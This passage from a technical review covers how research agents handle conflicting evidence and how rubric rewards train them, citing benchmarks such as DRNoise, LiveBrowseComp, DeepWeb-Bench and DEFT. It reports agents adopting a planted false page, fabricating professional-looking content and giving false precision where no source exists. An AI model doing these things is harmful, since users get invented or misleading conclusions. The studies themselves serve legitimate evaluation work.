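The missing combination would show what happens to the explanation when the reward doesn't depend on it. The agent might keep writing good explanations because they help it reach the right answer, or its explanations might become perfunctory. Imitation learning can't show this because it trains the agent on every word of the explanation.

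All the versions should start from the same model, such as the Qwen3-30B model that Lan and colleagues trained but never tested on reports. They should have the same teacher, tools, search limits and amount of training. Researchers would test each version before and after training, score citations separately, and repeat the runs to measure chance variation.

Two further tests would show which skill had changed. In one, every agent writes a report from the same folder of conflicting studies, so better searching can't raise its score. In the other, a single fixed model writes all the reports from the evidence each agent collected, so better writing can't raise the score. Suppose that, on an ordinary report benchmark, replacing brief answers with cited explanations adds 15 points, and replacing short-answer questions with open-ended ones adds only 2. If the open-ended questions add 10 points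 on the folder of conflicting studies, then training on them improves a skill that the ordinary benchmark barely measures, and a developer who used only that benchmark might wrongly conclude that they aren't worth using.

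## How finished agents handle disagreement, misleading pages and synthesis

Most tests of how agents weigh evidence use finished models, which differ in size, training data and much else. These tests can show that an agent has a weakness, but not that short-answer training caused it, because the weakness could equally come from pretraining (the earlier training on large amounts of text), the search engine or the prompt. They are still useful because they cover far larger models than the altered-Wikipedia experiments did, and some of their tasks are closer to the minimum-wage question.

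### One false page among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) measures what happens when one plausible page states a wrong answer while all the true evidence stays available. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. The answer is Brindle Components, but no document states it. An agent has to work it out from a vendor directory, certificate expiry dates and shipment records, or from a second chain of payment and gate records that leads to the same name. *DRNoise* then makes only one change to the collection, adding a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication, an answer the records refute.

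Five models attempted every task three times with the false page and three times without it. The last column covers only the tasks a model solved without the page, and shows the share of them on which it gave the planted answer when the page was present.

| Model | Right without the page | Right with it | Drop in points | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
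| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

The abstract's range of 66 to 88 points matches these results for the four models that initially solved most tasks. Qwen3-32B lost only 7 points because its initial score was low.

In the altered-Wikipedia tests, Yang and colleagues needed eight copies of a false claim to overturn 58–73% of right answers, across five base models and seven released search agents. In DRNoise, a single false page overturned at least as large a share in much stronger models, probably because only that page gives a direct answer, whereas in the Wikipedia tests one passage stated the right answer outright. The DRNoise team checked this with GPT-5.4 by replacing one chain of records with a true report that states the answer, and the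 share of switched answers fell from 84% to 36%.

That 36% is close to the rate for Yang's small agents, which switched on about a third of questions even after retrieving the primary passage. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4 may sometimes have missed the true report, but it provides no evidence that a larger model is better at choosing between two direct statements.

### Stopping early and misusing what was found

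The DRNoise team separates two ways of ending up with the false answer. Let *r* be the chance that an agent sees enough to refute the false claim before it stops searching. Let *δ*₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer without having seen a refutation, and *δ*₁ the chance that it does so despite having seen one. The overall chance of a false answer is then

*d* = (1 − *r*)*δ*₀ + *r δ*₁

Even an agent with *δ*₁ = 0, which always rejects a claim it has refuted, can fail often. Suppose the refutation takes *m* searches and the agent stops before each one with probability *s*. It stops too early with probability

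1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, that is 67%. The same agent could solve every task in the clean collection, where nothing leads it to stop early.

GPT-5.4's sessions partly fit this account. Adding the false page cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5 and reduced the number of tasks on which it retrieved a complete chain of records from 45 to 16. When the team gave the model all the records at once, without a search, it solved all 100 tasks without the false page and 91 with it. Search-R1 also searched less once copies of a claim filled its results, so early stopping appeared in both kinds of test.

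They agree less about what happens afterwards. Yang and colleagues concluded that agents weigh evidence well once they have it. But of the 16 DRNoise sessions in which GPT-5.4 retrieved a complete chain, at least 10 ended with the false answer, compared with 8 in 100 when it received the records directly. Sixteen sessions is a small sample, and each search returned only extracts from the documents, so a retrieved record may not have included the decisive line. However, the team read one session of the supplier task and confirmed that the agent answered Orison even though the extracts ruled out Orison and identified Brindle. Combining records from several searches seems harder than combining the same records in one block of text or trusting a passage that states the answer.

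### One model under different instructions

The DRNoise team also changed the prompt, the false page and the available evidence while keeping GPT-5.4 itself the same. These are single runs.

| Set-up for GPT-5.4 | Right answers out of 100 | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| False trade review, ordinary prompt | 12 | 84.0% |
| Prompt adds a general instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
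| Prompt distinguishes summaries from records (two versions) | 67 and 64 | 19.8% and 21.0% |
| False claim appears in a hedged, anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim appears in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| One true report states the answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| Model receives all the records, with no search | 91 | 8.0% |

Changing the prompt cut the switch rate from 84% to 20% without any training. Readers might blame the model's training tasks if they saw only the first row, or conclude that training had gone well if they saw only the third. The third row somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the people who wrote those instructions knew what the trap was. Still, it shows that GPT-5.4 had the skill and didn't use it by default.

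The model also gave less weight to the forum post, so it takes some account of a claim's source. But it gave an audit report no more weight than a trade review.

Other set-ups had the same weakness. MiroFlow, a different research program running the same model, fell from 70% to 22%. With a keyword search engine, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks in the clean collection, and it changed its answer on all 23 when the false page was present.

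Every DRNoise task has a single right answer, so a developer could train against this weakness with an answer key, as Yang and colleagues did with their altered collections. The developers of GPT-5.4 and the other commercial models haven't published their mix of training tasks, so it is unknown whether any of these models had such training.

### Copies and independent sources

Agents can give a claim too much weight when it is repeated. Yang and colleagues cite an audit by Zhou and colleagues, who tested agents without further training and found that they count paraphrased copies of a claim as independent support.

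A grading prompt in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a method for counting independent sources. The grader traces each source an agent cites to the ultimate origin of its support, called the evidence root, and groups the sources by root. Two newspapers that both rely on an Associated Press story share one root, as do ten articles about one minimum-wage study. Two reporters who gathered facts separately at the same event have separate roots, because each can check the other. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) points out that journalists' two-source rule works the same way, counting independent sources rather than publications.

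*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models heavily discount exact repetitions without being told to. A paraphrase removes the easiest clue that two passages are the same, which may be why paraphrases fool agents more often. The paper also found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the text confirms the claim. A copy that names a respectable source could therefore get more weight than it deserves.

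Repeated evidence may harm an agent's search more than its final judgement. *GraphEcho* (2026) tested agents that follow links through a network of evidence, and controlled how often the same support appeared. Redundant support had mixed effects on the agents' verdicts, but it consistently made them revisit material. A remedy tested in the same paper reduced the revisiting and improved accuracy on artificial tasks. But it also made the agents find fewer of the relevant sources and lowered their accuracy on SciFact, a set of real scientific claims. An agent that avoids repetition by searching less can miss a study that disagrees.

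### Whether the documents read represent the evidence

An agent that reads only accurate pages can still reach a misleading conclusion if the selection is one-sided. A minimum-wage report might cite four studies that find job losses, describe each correctly, and conclude that economists agree. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) credits *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) with documenting real cases of this kind, in which the citations support a report's claims but the claims conflict with the wider science. Such a report would pass a check of each citation against its source.

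Huang and colleagues also had agents check claims and then review each other's verdicts. Verdicts were more accurate after review, and a weaker agent reviewing a stronger one did about as well as a stronger agent reviewing a weaker one. They infer that the available evidence limits accuracy more than the agents' skill at judging between verdicts does. This inference is closer to Yang's conclusion than to the results of the DRNoise sessions.

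Xiao and colleagues measure one-sided reading directly. They fix a pool of *N* documents in advance and give each document *i* a score *Yᵢ* between −1 and 1 for how strongly it supports one side of a question. The target is the average over the whole pool:

*θ*\* = (*Y*₁ + … + *Y_N*) / *N*

If six of ten minimum-wage studies find job losses (+1) and four find none (−1), the target is the average, 0.2. An agent that reads only three of the studies that find losses gets an average of 1.

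Their estimator, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), tries to recover the target from one search. Before the search, a separate model predicts a score *mᵢ* for every document in the pool, and *m̄* is the average prediction. Each document that the agent then opens reveals how wrong its prediction was, and the estimator adds these errors with weights:

estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) Σ (*Y* − *m*) / (*N p s*)

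*K* is the largest number of rounds allowed, *p* is the probability that the agent would pick that document in that round, and *s* is the probability that the search would reach that round. In a pool of ten, a document with a 40% chance of selection gets a weight of 1/(10 × 0.4) = 0.25. One with a 5% chance gets a weight of 2, because it represents the unlikely documents that the agent didn't open.

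A single round shows why this works. The agent picks document *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the pick contributes (*Yᵢ* − *mᵢ*)/(*N pᵢ*). On average the two *pᵢ* cancel, leaving the mean prediction error over the whole pool. Adding *m̄* then gives *θ*\*. This requires every document to have some chance of selection and a program to have logged the true probabilities. Commercial agents on the open web meet neither condition, and nobody could list the pool, so the method suits only controlled collections.

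Large weights make the estimate vary widely when the agent has read only a few documents, so CESS applies only part of the correction, about 55% in the main test. That test used 200 questions about how a treatment affects some outcome, drawn from MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds. The average over the documents they read missed the target by 0.174, compared with 0.189 for the full correction and 0.158 for CESS. Putting the supporting studies first instead of the opposing ones shifted the document average by 0.24 and the CESS estimate by 0.15.

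Xiao and colleagues also ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debating questions with arguments on both sides. In 49% of searches, the average stance of the first two documents it opened was wrong on a scale of for, neutral or against. An unbiased reader would also do badly, because two documents drawn at random from an evenly split pool fall on the same side about half the time.

The effect of order is better evidence. Reversing the order moved the average by 0.58, even though the two searches in each pair started from the same point and shared their random draws. By the fourth round, the two searches were issuing different queries in 64% of pairs, so the first documents an agent reads influence what it looks for next. CESS cut the error on these questions from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of that improvement came from the prior predictions, which had an error of 0.240 without using anything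 from the search.

A corrected estimate can't show how much the agent's choices skewed its reading, because if the correction works, every search of the same pool gives the same estimate on average, however skewed the reading was. Xiao and colleagues therefore varied whether the agent made those choices. On 200 MS2 questions, either the agent picked the documents or a program picked them at random, and the agent either decided when to stop or had to complete ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times per question with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 searches.

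They measured how well each effect repeated on the same question, using a correlation that is near 1 for effects that recur and near 0 for noise. The correlation was about 0.68 for picking documents and about 0.10 for stopping. On a given question, an agent's choice of documents shifts the evidence in much the same direction each time, while its decision to stop has no consistent effect. This doesn't conflict with DRNoise, because there a planted page gave agents a reason to stop at one particular answer.

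The target counts every document equally, although Xiao and colleagues note that other weights are possible. An agent that rightly set aside four badly designed studies would therefore score as biased. The method tests whether an agent has sampled the evidence fairly, which it must do before weighing that evidence.

### Searching or confirming a guess

*LiveBrowseComp* offers reasons to discount the short-answer scores that developers often cite as proof that their agents search well. Without search tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When agents had search tools, more than half of their queries came from ideas that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. When a search returned evidence for the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

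The team then removed all documents that supported the right answer and left the search tool working. The average score of six models fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with them. The paper attributes the drop to failed searches pulling agents away from correct answers they already know. But some agents may have searched, found no support and said so, which is honest but scores zero. The scores don't distinguish these agents from ones that abandoned a correct answer, so the drop is weaker evidence for the paper's explanation than it appears.

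The benchmark the team built in response avoids the problem. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published in the previous 90 days. One asks for the exact name of a software product with a security flaw, from clues that include a Canadian vendor named partly after a nesting bird. The answer is WorkTime. No model scored above 2% without tools. People solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.

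| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but across all eleven models it ranges from about 14 to 36. Each model kept between 46% and 73% of its BrowseComp score. This suggests that agents do search, but that a good part of a high score on older questions still comes from what the model already knew.

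*LiveBrowseComp* tests only finished agents, but this matters for training too. An exact-match reward is the same whether the agent remembered the answer or found it by searching. If a developer's questions concern old facts, an agent can earn much of its reward by guessing first and then looking for confirmation. That habit would be risky on a contested question, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that models adopt a source's error more readily when it matches an answer they already find plausible.

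### Conflicting figures, missing figures and synthesis

*DeepWeb-Bench* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks that resemble an analyst's spreadsheet. Each of the 100 tasks has eight comparable companies or other entities as rows and eight questions as columns. One column requires a figure that appears directly in an official document. Six require calculation or reasoning from several figures. The last, called Calibration, covers cases where sources conflict or no authoritative source gives the figure, so the right response may be a range or "not available".

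In one Calibration item, the company doesn't publish the requested figure. Qwen 3.6 Plus gave a precise number from an anonymous blog and scored 0. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a wide range with a method and scored 0.5. Claude Opus 4.7 answered that the figure was not available, explained why, and scored 1. Unlike exact match on ordinary questions, this scoring rewards abstention and penalises false precision.

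GPT-5.5 scored highest of the nine models tested, with 33.4% overall, and the average was 27.2%. The models averaged 27.7% on calibration cells, compared with 32.8% on looking up stated figures and about 26% on calculation and reasoning. Handling conflicts and gaps was therefore no harder for these models than calculation and reasoning.

Xie and colleagues conclude that retrieval is not the bottleneck. Two annotators sorted 500 failed cells by cause:

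| Cause of failure | Top four models | Other five models |
|---|---|---|
| A precise answer where none was justified | 22% | 38% |
| Silent choice between sources | 18% | 14% |
| Right inputs, wrong calculation | 31% | 24% |
| Drifting from the question's scope | 15% | 12% |
| Failing to find a public source | 14% | 12% |

The table supports the conclusion, but the reported scores make it less secure. Models averaged only a third of the marks on cells that just required looking up a disclosed figure. Some of those failures may come from the 30-minute limit for 64 cells, since unanswered cells score zero. The benchmark also relies heavily on company filings, which are easier to find than a passage buried under copies. Its low share of search failures therefore reflects an easier search more than it contradicts the altered-Wikipedia results.

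The calculation failures are synthesis errors that a short answer alone would hide. When asked for the carmaker BYD's gross profit per vehicle, GPT-5.5 found the right margin, revenue and deliveries, but applied the vehicle margin to the whole company's revenue. From the figures given, its answer should have been about 29% too high, although the paper describes it as 34% too low. Either way, the answer is wrong, and an exact-match reward would not distinguish this mistake from a failed search.

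Reports without numerical answers need a different kind of diagnosis. OPPO's AI agent team (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, collected about 1,000 reports, used five language models to label what had gone wrong, and had three experts refine the categories. The result is a taxonomy of 14 failure modes called DEFT. The abstract claims that agents struggle with integrating evidence, verifying it and adapting their plans, and not with understanding the task. The shares support this only in part:

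| Failure mode | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Fabricated content that looks professional | 18.95% |
| Gathering too little information | 16.30% |
| Lack of analytical depth | 11.09% |
| Departing from the requested content or format | 10.73% |
| Misunderstanding the requirements | 10.55% |
| Failing to verify | 8.72% |
| Sticking to a rigid plan | 5.60% |
| Failing to integrate information | 2.91% |

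The three weaknesses named in the abstract together account for about 17% of failures, but each is less common than misunderstanding the requirements, which accounts for 10.55%. The shares more clearly support the simpler conclusion that agents often gather too little information and invent the rest. The OPPO team found that these two failures tend to occur together.

An agent trained never to abstain might behave like this, and so might one trained to write long, polished reports. The study includes both kinds. Tongyi DeepResearch, which was trained on short answers, had the lowest overall report quality of the 13 systems the OPPO team scored, but it satisfied 67.5% of the expert-written checklist items, the second-highest share. This is another case where short-answer training went with good coverage and weak writing.

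### Opposite verdicts on the same two companies

The newest models in any of these tests are gpt-5.6-terra and claude-sonnet-5, which appear in a small study by Sharma and Suchdev (2026), *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*. None of the tests includes the strongest models available in late 2026, so it is unclear whether the Orison review would still mislead those.

Sharma and Suchdev had an OpenAI agent and an Anthropic agent compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses over the next five years. One prompt asked for special attention to long-term growth potential, one asked for special attention to long-term resilience, and one gave no priority. Each agent answered each prompt six times, producing 36 reports. None of the prompts defined growth or resilience, so the agents had to decide how to judge them.

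Of the 24 reports with a stated priority, 21 focused on it. Six of the 12 growth reports named a stronger company. All four from the OpenAI agent favoured Microsoft after allowing for risk or predictability, while both from the Anthropic agent favoured Alphabet because it was growing faster. The two agents' reports contained much the same facts. Every OpenAI report also said that Alphabet had more upside, and one of the Anthropic growth reports said that Microsoft offered more protection against losses. The agents differed in how much weight they gave each consideration, and many economists disagree about the minimum wage for the same reason.

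All nine reports that ranked the companies put Microsoft first on resilience, but for partly different reasons. The OpenAI agent cited Microsoft's lower exposure to economic and advertising cycles, and the Anthropic agent cited its credit ratings. Credit ratings measure how likely a company is to repay its debts, so a user who wanted to know how the business would cope with a recession might not accept a rating as an answer, even if every citation was correct.

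An answer key could be used to check the growth rates and ratings in these reports, but not whether steady growth is better than fast growth, because that depends on the user, and neither agent asked what the user preferred. Six growth rankings are too few to establish a stable difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Sharma and Suchdev don't claim one. The OpenAI agent opened documents and took 94% of its citations from the same nine, mostly the companies' own filings. The Anthropic agent cited 391 different sources across its 18 reports but never opened a page, relying instead on the content of the search results. Any of these differences in method could have produced the opposite verdicts, as could the models' training.

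## Training on open-ended reports with rubrics

Developers can't use an answer key to score a judgement such as whether Microsoft or Alphabet is the stronger company, so those who train agents to write reports have increasingly turned to rubrics. A rubric replaces the hard question of how good a report is with several narrower ones that a judge model can answer separately.

### From criteria to a reward

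DR Tulu, the agent that Shao and colleagues trained on long-form questions, uses a common form of the calculation. Each criterion *k* has a weight *wₖ*, and the judge model gives the report a score *jₖ* of 0, 0.5 or 1 on it. The report's score is

*S* = Σ *wₖ jₖ* / Σ⁺ *wₖ*

where Σ⁺ adds up only the positive weights. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, and a score of 1 on it means that the report has the fault. An invented rubric for the minimum-wage question might give:

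| Criterion | Weight | Judge's score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports what the main studies found | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Explains why their results might differ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| States what remains uncertain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Counts articles about one study as separate evidence | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The contributions add up to 2 and the positive weights add up to 6, so the report earns 0.33. Without the fault, it would earn 0.67. Leaving the −2 out of the denominator keeps the maximum at 1, since a flawless report would otherwise score 6/4, or 1.5.

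The agent writes several reports on the same question, and the group method compares their scores, as it does for short answers. Eight mediocre reports will usually differ on some criterion, so the agent can learn from them, whereas it learns nothing from eight wrong short answers because they all score 0.

This partial credit has a drawback, which *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses mathematically. The paper compares a checklist of *K* yes-or-no criteria with a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, the variance of the checklist score is at most 1/(4*K*), while the variance of a single verdict can be as high as 1/4. With seven criteria, the standard deviation is at most 0.19 instead of 0.5.

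However, the checklist also rewards reports that get the most important thing wrong. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on each criterion, and a report meets six of seven criteria but draws the wrong conclusion. Its expected score is still 0.79. A theorem by Dash and colleagues guarantees that the checklist gives the better training signal only if a single overall verdict would mistakenly pass such reports at least 65% of the time or so. For a report that meets only two of the seven criteria, the threshold is about 14%. Rubrics should therefore be good at separating poor reports from mediocre ones, but much worse at catching one decisive mistake in an otherwise good report. The theorem treats any missed criterion as failure, which suits the paper's experiments on following instructions better than research, where a report with one omission can still be useful.

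### Criteria that change during training

Someone has to write the criteria, and a list written in advance can miss both the best evidence and the agent's worst habits. Shao and colleagues let the list change as the agent learns:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each question and gives the results to GPT-4.1, which writes the initial criteria. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent researches the question several times and writes a report each time.
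3. GPT-4.1 reads these reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria that separate the better reports from the worse ones, or none if the existing list is good enough. Positive criteria describe a strength or a newly found fact, and negative criteria describe a fault.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report on every criterion, and the weighted scores update the agent.
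5. The program calculates the standard deviation of the reports' scores on each added criterion. It deletes those with a standard deviation of zero and keeps a limited number of those with the highest.

Suppose four reports all score 1 on the first criterion. They score 1, 0, 1 and 0 on the second, and 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 on the third. The standard deviations are 0, 0.5 and 0.22, so the program deletes the first criterion, keeps the second, and keeps the third if there is room.

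With this method, the model that writes the criteria has information that the agent lacked while writing its report. If one report out of eight found an important study on teenage employment, comparing the reports shows what the other seven missed. The resulting criteria are also more specific. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that state what a report should contain, such as "mention benchmarks A and B", from vaguer ones that only require it to discuss benchmarks. A language model classified 22% of the criteria written without a search as specific, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training.

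In a small demonstration, the team trained a model on a single request for a survey paper. Some of its answers contained Python code, which nobody would think to prohibit in advance. GPT-4.1 wrote a negative criterion for the code, which then became less common.

### Testing the parts of the method

To test how much the source of the criteria matters, Shao and colleagues trained an early version of the agent, which had already been trained by imitation, for 500 steps with three kinds of fixed rubric. The averages without ScholarQA, a benchmark that weights citations heavily, are calculated from their results.

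| Rubric | ScholarQA | Other three benchmarks | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 48.5 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 46.2 | 54.8 |
| Written for each question without a search | 83.2 | 46.3 | 55.6 |
| Written for each question from search results | 82.8 | 48.0 | 56.7 |

Search-based rubrics did best overall, but all of the improvement came from ScholarQA. On the other three benchmarks, every kind of rubric left the agent slightly worse than before, probably partly because these runs were short and used only scientific questions. Over the full training run, with more varied questions and changing criteria, the average on those three benchmarks rose from 48.5 to 58.0.

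Keeping only the initial search-based criteria, without the changing ones, lowered scores by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Both versions beat a run with random rewards. That comparison was necessary because DR Tulu is built on a Qwen model, and Qwen models sometimes improve even when the rewards carry no information.

The method also worked with a much weaker judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, both wrote the criteria and applied them, the agent averaged 58.3 after 1,000 steps, 1.3 points behind the version with GPT judges. Both versions started at 53.9. Shao and colleagues conclude that the agent isn't just learning from a stronger model, which seems right for ScholarQA, where the two versions gained 13.0 and 13.5 points. On the other three benchmarks, the agent gained an average of 2.3 points with the GPT judges and only 0.8 with Qwen. Judge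 quality may therefore matter more for a report's content than for its citations.

### Other sources of criteria

Lv and colleagues train the model that writes the rubrics. It writes a rubric for a question, and a judge model uses that rubric to score two reports that experts have already compared. The rubric earns +1 if it ranks the experts' choice higher and −1 if it doesn't. The reward also includes a judge model's rating of the rubric itself, and a badly formatted rubric loses a point. The experts' choices serve as an answer key for training the model, which can then write rubrics for new questions without more expert comparisons. On pairs of reports held back from training, the trained model's rubrics agreed with the experts more often than generic rubrics or those from an untrained model. Agents trained with the learned rubrics also scored higher on DeepResearch Bench.

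These rubrics depend on which reports the experts compared. Lv and colleagues removed reports with evident factual errors or disorganised citations, then kept the two best for each question. Comparing similar reports shows fine differences, but the experts seldom had to choose between a report that handled its evidence soundly and one that plainly didn't.

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) start with a topic from a collection of documents and write the research question last. A language model first splits the topic into narrower questions, up to three levels deep, each attached to documents that help answer it. For the minimum wage, these might cover teenagers, restaurants and small towns. A model then works up from the narrowest questions, writing both a research question that covers them and the criteria for judging an answer, so every criterion matches something the research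 question asks for. A second model checks each question and its criteria, and it revised more than nine in ten of the pairs that the team kept.

This method applies the backward construction of short-answer questions to reports, and it has a similar side effect. A branch stops growing when the model can't find documents to support it, so the method seldom produces a question whose right answer is that nobody knows.

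The resulting agent averaged 68.3 on three report benchmarks after 750 GPU hours of training, compared with 68.2 for DR Tulu after 9,700. The hours are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different hardware, and Zhu and colleagues trained on a local document collection instead of the live web. But their agent also needed 6.8 times fewer practice reports. The DR Tulu score is for an earlier version, and the final version averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues' agent reached 69.4 with twice as many training questions, so the reduction in computing time looks real and the quality about equal.

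Zhu and colleagues kept the questions fixed, trained for 75 steps, and got 63.3 with rubrics written from search results and 64.8 with rubrics written without a search, the reverse of Shao's order. Rubrics from the evidence trees gave 65.6 before revision and 67.1 after it. The gaps are small and the training runs were short, so it is still unclear whether one search before writing the criteria helps.

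Zhu and colleagues also tested the rubrics directly by replacing three to five facts in each of 750 reports, such as names, dates or a "not", with plausible errors. The evidence-tree rubrics scored the original report higher than the corrupted one in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for the search-based rubrics. This is good evidence that tying criteria to documents helps a judge notice false facts. It doesn't show whether the judge would notice an unreasonable conclusion in a report with accurate facts.

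*QUEST* scores each report beside a reference report written by another model. Its team first tried scoring reports alone on a three-level scale, but about half of them scored close to 1. They then tried judging each report as a win, tie or loss against the reference, and the agent lost almost every time. Training directly on pairs of better and worse reports was unstable and brought no improvement. In the final method, the judge gives both reports a weighted score, and the agent's result is its score divided by the sum of the two. If the agent's report gets 0.72 and the reference gets 0.80, the result is 0.72/1.52, or 0.474. *QUEST* converts this result into one of five reward levels, a reward of 0.5 in this example, and gives the full reward to any report at least as good as the reference.

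The agent's citations also count:

*R* = 0.75 *s* + 0.25 *f s*

Here *s* is the rubric reward and *f* is the share of checked citations that support their claims. With *s* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.8, the reward is 0.475. Because *s* multiplies both terms, a report that fails the rubric gets no reward for accurate citations.

### Credit for separate stages

A reward for the finished report, like one from an answer key, gives every step of a session the same credit. Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEM*, divide each session into four stages: planning, research, review of the evidence, and writing. A judge model compares several sessions on the same question, writes criteria for every stage and scores each stage separately. Each stage then gets credit for its own score *Rₖ* and for what it made possible later:

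*Gₖ* = *Rₖ* + Σ *λₖⱼ Rⱼ*  (over later stages *j*)

Suppose the research stage scores 0.3, the review 0.6 and the report 0.5, and each *λ* is 0.5. The research stage gets 0.3 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.85. The group method compares this total only with those of the research stages in other sessions. The review stage is the most relevant to evidence weighing because the agent uses it to set out which evidence meets which criterion before writing the report. If the judge can score this stage well, the agent is rewarded for weighing the evidence as well as for the finished text.

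The team also trains the same model to write short lessons from its finished sessions to consult in later ones. With both additions, the agent averaged 55.5 on four report benchmarks, compared with 53.6 for the earlier version of DR Tulu. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new training method, because the RubricEM agent was already 3.2 points ahead before reinforcement learning and gained 6.3 points from it, while DR Tulu gained 7.6. In a fairer test, the team started four runs from the same model and trained each for 600 steps. Credit by stage and the written lessons each improved on a version of Shao's method that judged only final reports, and the combination did best. Li and colleagues tested the resulting agents on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of the differences.

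The RubricEM agent also got better at short answers, although its reinforcement learning used only long-form questions. Its average on four short-answer tests rose from 67.8 to 73.5. Most of the gain came from DeepSearchQA, a hard search test, where its score rose from 37.0 to 53.0. Its SimpleQA score barely changed. DR Tulu's gains followed the same pattern. Both agents had practised short answers during imitation, so these results show that report training can build on those skills, but they don't show that it could replace short-answer practice.

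### Grading how an answer handles conflict

None of these rubrics has to include a criterion about conflicting sources. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, the October 2026 paper discussed earlier, makes the handling of conflicting sources a fixed part of the reward. A grader runs a series of checks on each answer and stops at the first failure. It checks whether the main claim cites a relevant document, whether several sources support the claim, whether those sources are independent, and whether the answer mentions any disagreement between sources. If the sources agree, the grader then checks that the answer doesn't claim too much or too little. If they conflict, the answer has to attribute each view to its source, then weigh the sources by authority, recency and internal consistency.

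The team first applied the checks to 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant that had already passed a correctness check. 85 relied on sources that weren't independent, and 32 missed a conflict among the retrieved documents. Only 85 passed every check. An exact-match reward would have given all 256 the same score, so this is direct evidence of flaws that answer keys don't detect, though it comes from a single product.

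Ordinary answers seldom get as far as the later checks, so the team built training examples by taking real questions with their search results, adding documents where necessary, and rewriting the answers to fail at a chosen check. A small model trained on these examples graded 83.9% of test answers correctly, up from 38.3%. The team then used it as the only reward for Qwen3-8B. The documents were fixed in advance, so training could change only how the model used them. A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded answers to 512 questions before and after:

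| First check failed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant citation | 186 | 20 |
| Several supporting sources | 42 | 4 |
| Independent sources | 123 | 172 |
| Noticing a conflict | 63 | 110 |
| Stating agreement fairly, or attributing the disagreement | 53 | 123 |
| Weighing the conflict | 20 | 33 |
| None | 25 | 50 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, the average score rose from 2.83 to 4.19, and the share of answers that passed every check doubled, from 4.9% to 9.8%. But most of the improvement came in the early checks, as the table shows. Among answers that reached the check for noticing conflicts, 39% failed it before training and 35% afterwards. About a quarter of those that passed it also passed all the remaining checks, both before and after training. The model learned to cite several sources, but its handling of disagreement hardly changed. The comparison is imperfect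 because answers to harder questions may have reached the later checks after training.

The grader checks whether the evidence supports an answer, not whether the answer is true, so a well-supported answer can be wrong. Its standards for weighing conflicting sources also work better in some cases than others. Recency settles which of two pages gives a company's current chief executive, but two recent minimum-wage studies in respected journals can still disagree.

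### Whether rubrics remove the bias or move it

Rubrics reduce the part of verifiability bias that comes from choosing questions. Short-answer pipelines have to discard the minimum-wage question, whereas Shao and colleagues could train on real users' questions without knowing the answers. They kept 10% to 20% of those questions, selecting them by how much searching and synthesis they required rather than by whether their answers could be checked.

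Verifiability bias can return in the choice of criteria. A judge model can easily check whether a report mentions a study. Checking whether the report gives the study the right weight is harder, because the judge needs a correct weight to compare against. Under Shao's instructions, new criteria should be "observable, objective, actionable", which favours the first kind of check. In the training data of Zhu and colleagues, 58.4% of criteria concern facts that a document supports. The other 41.6% concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning, so much of a rubric's reward can depend on judgement. But those criteria come with no supporting documents, so the judge has to rely on its own assessment where an answer key would be most useful.

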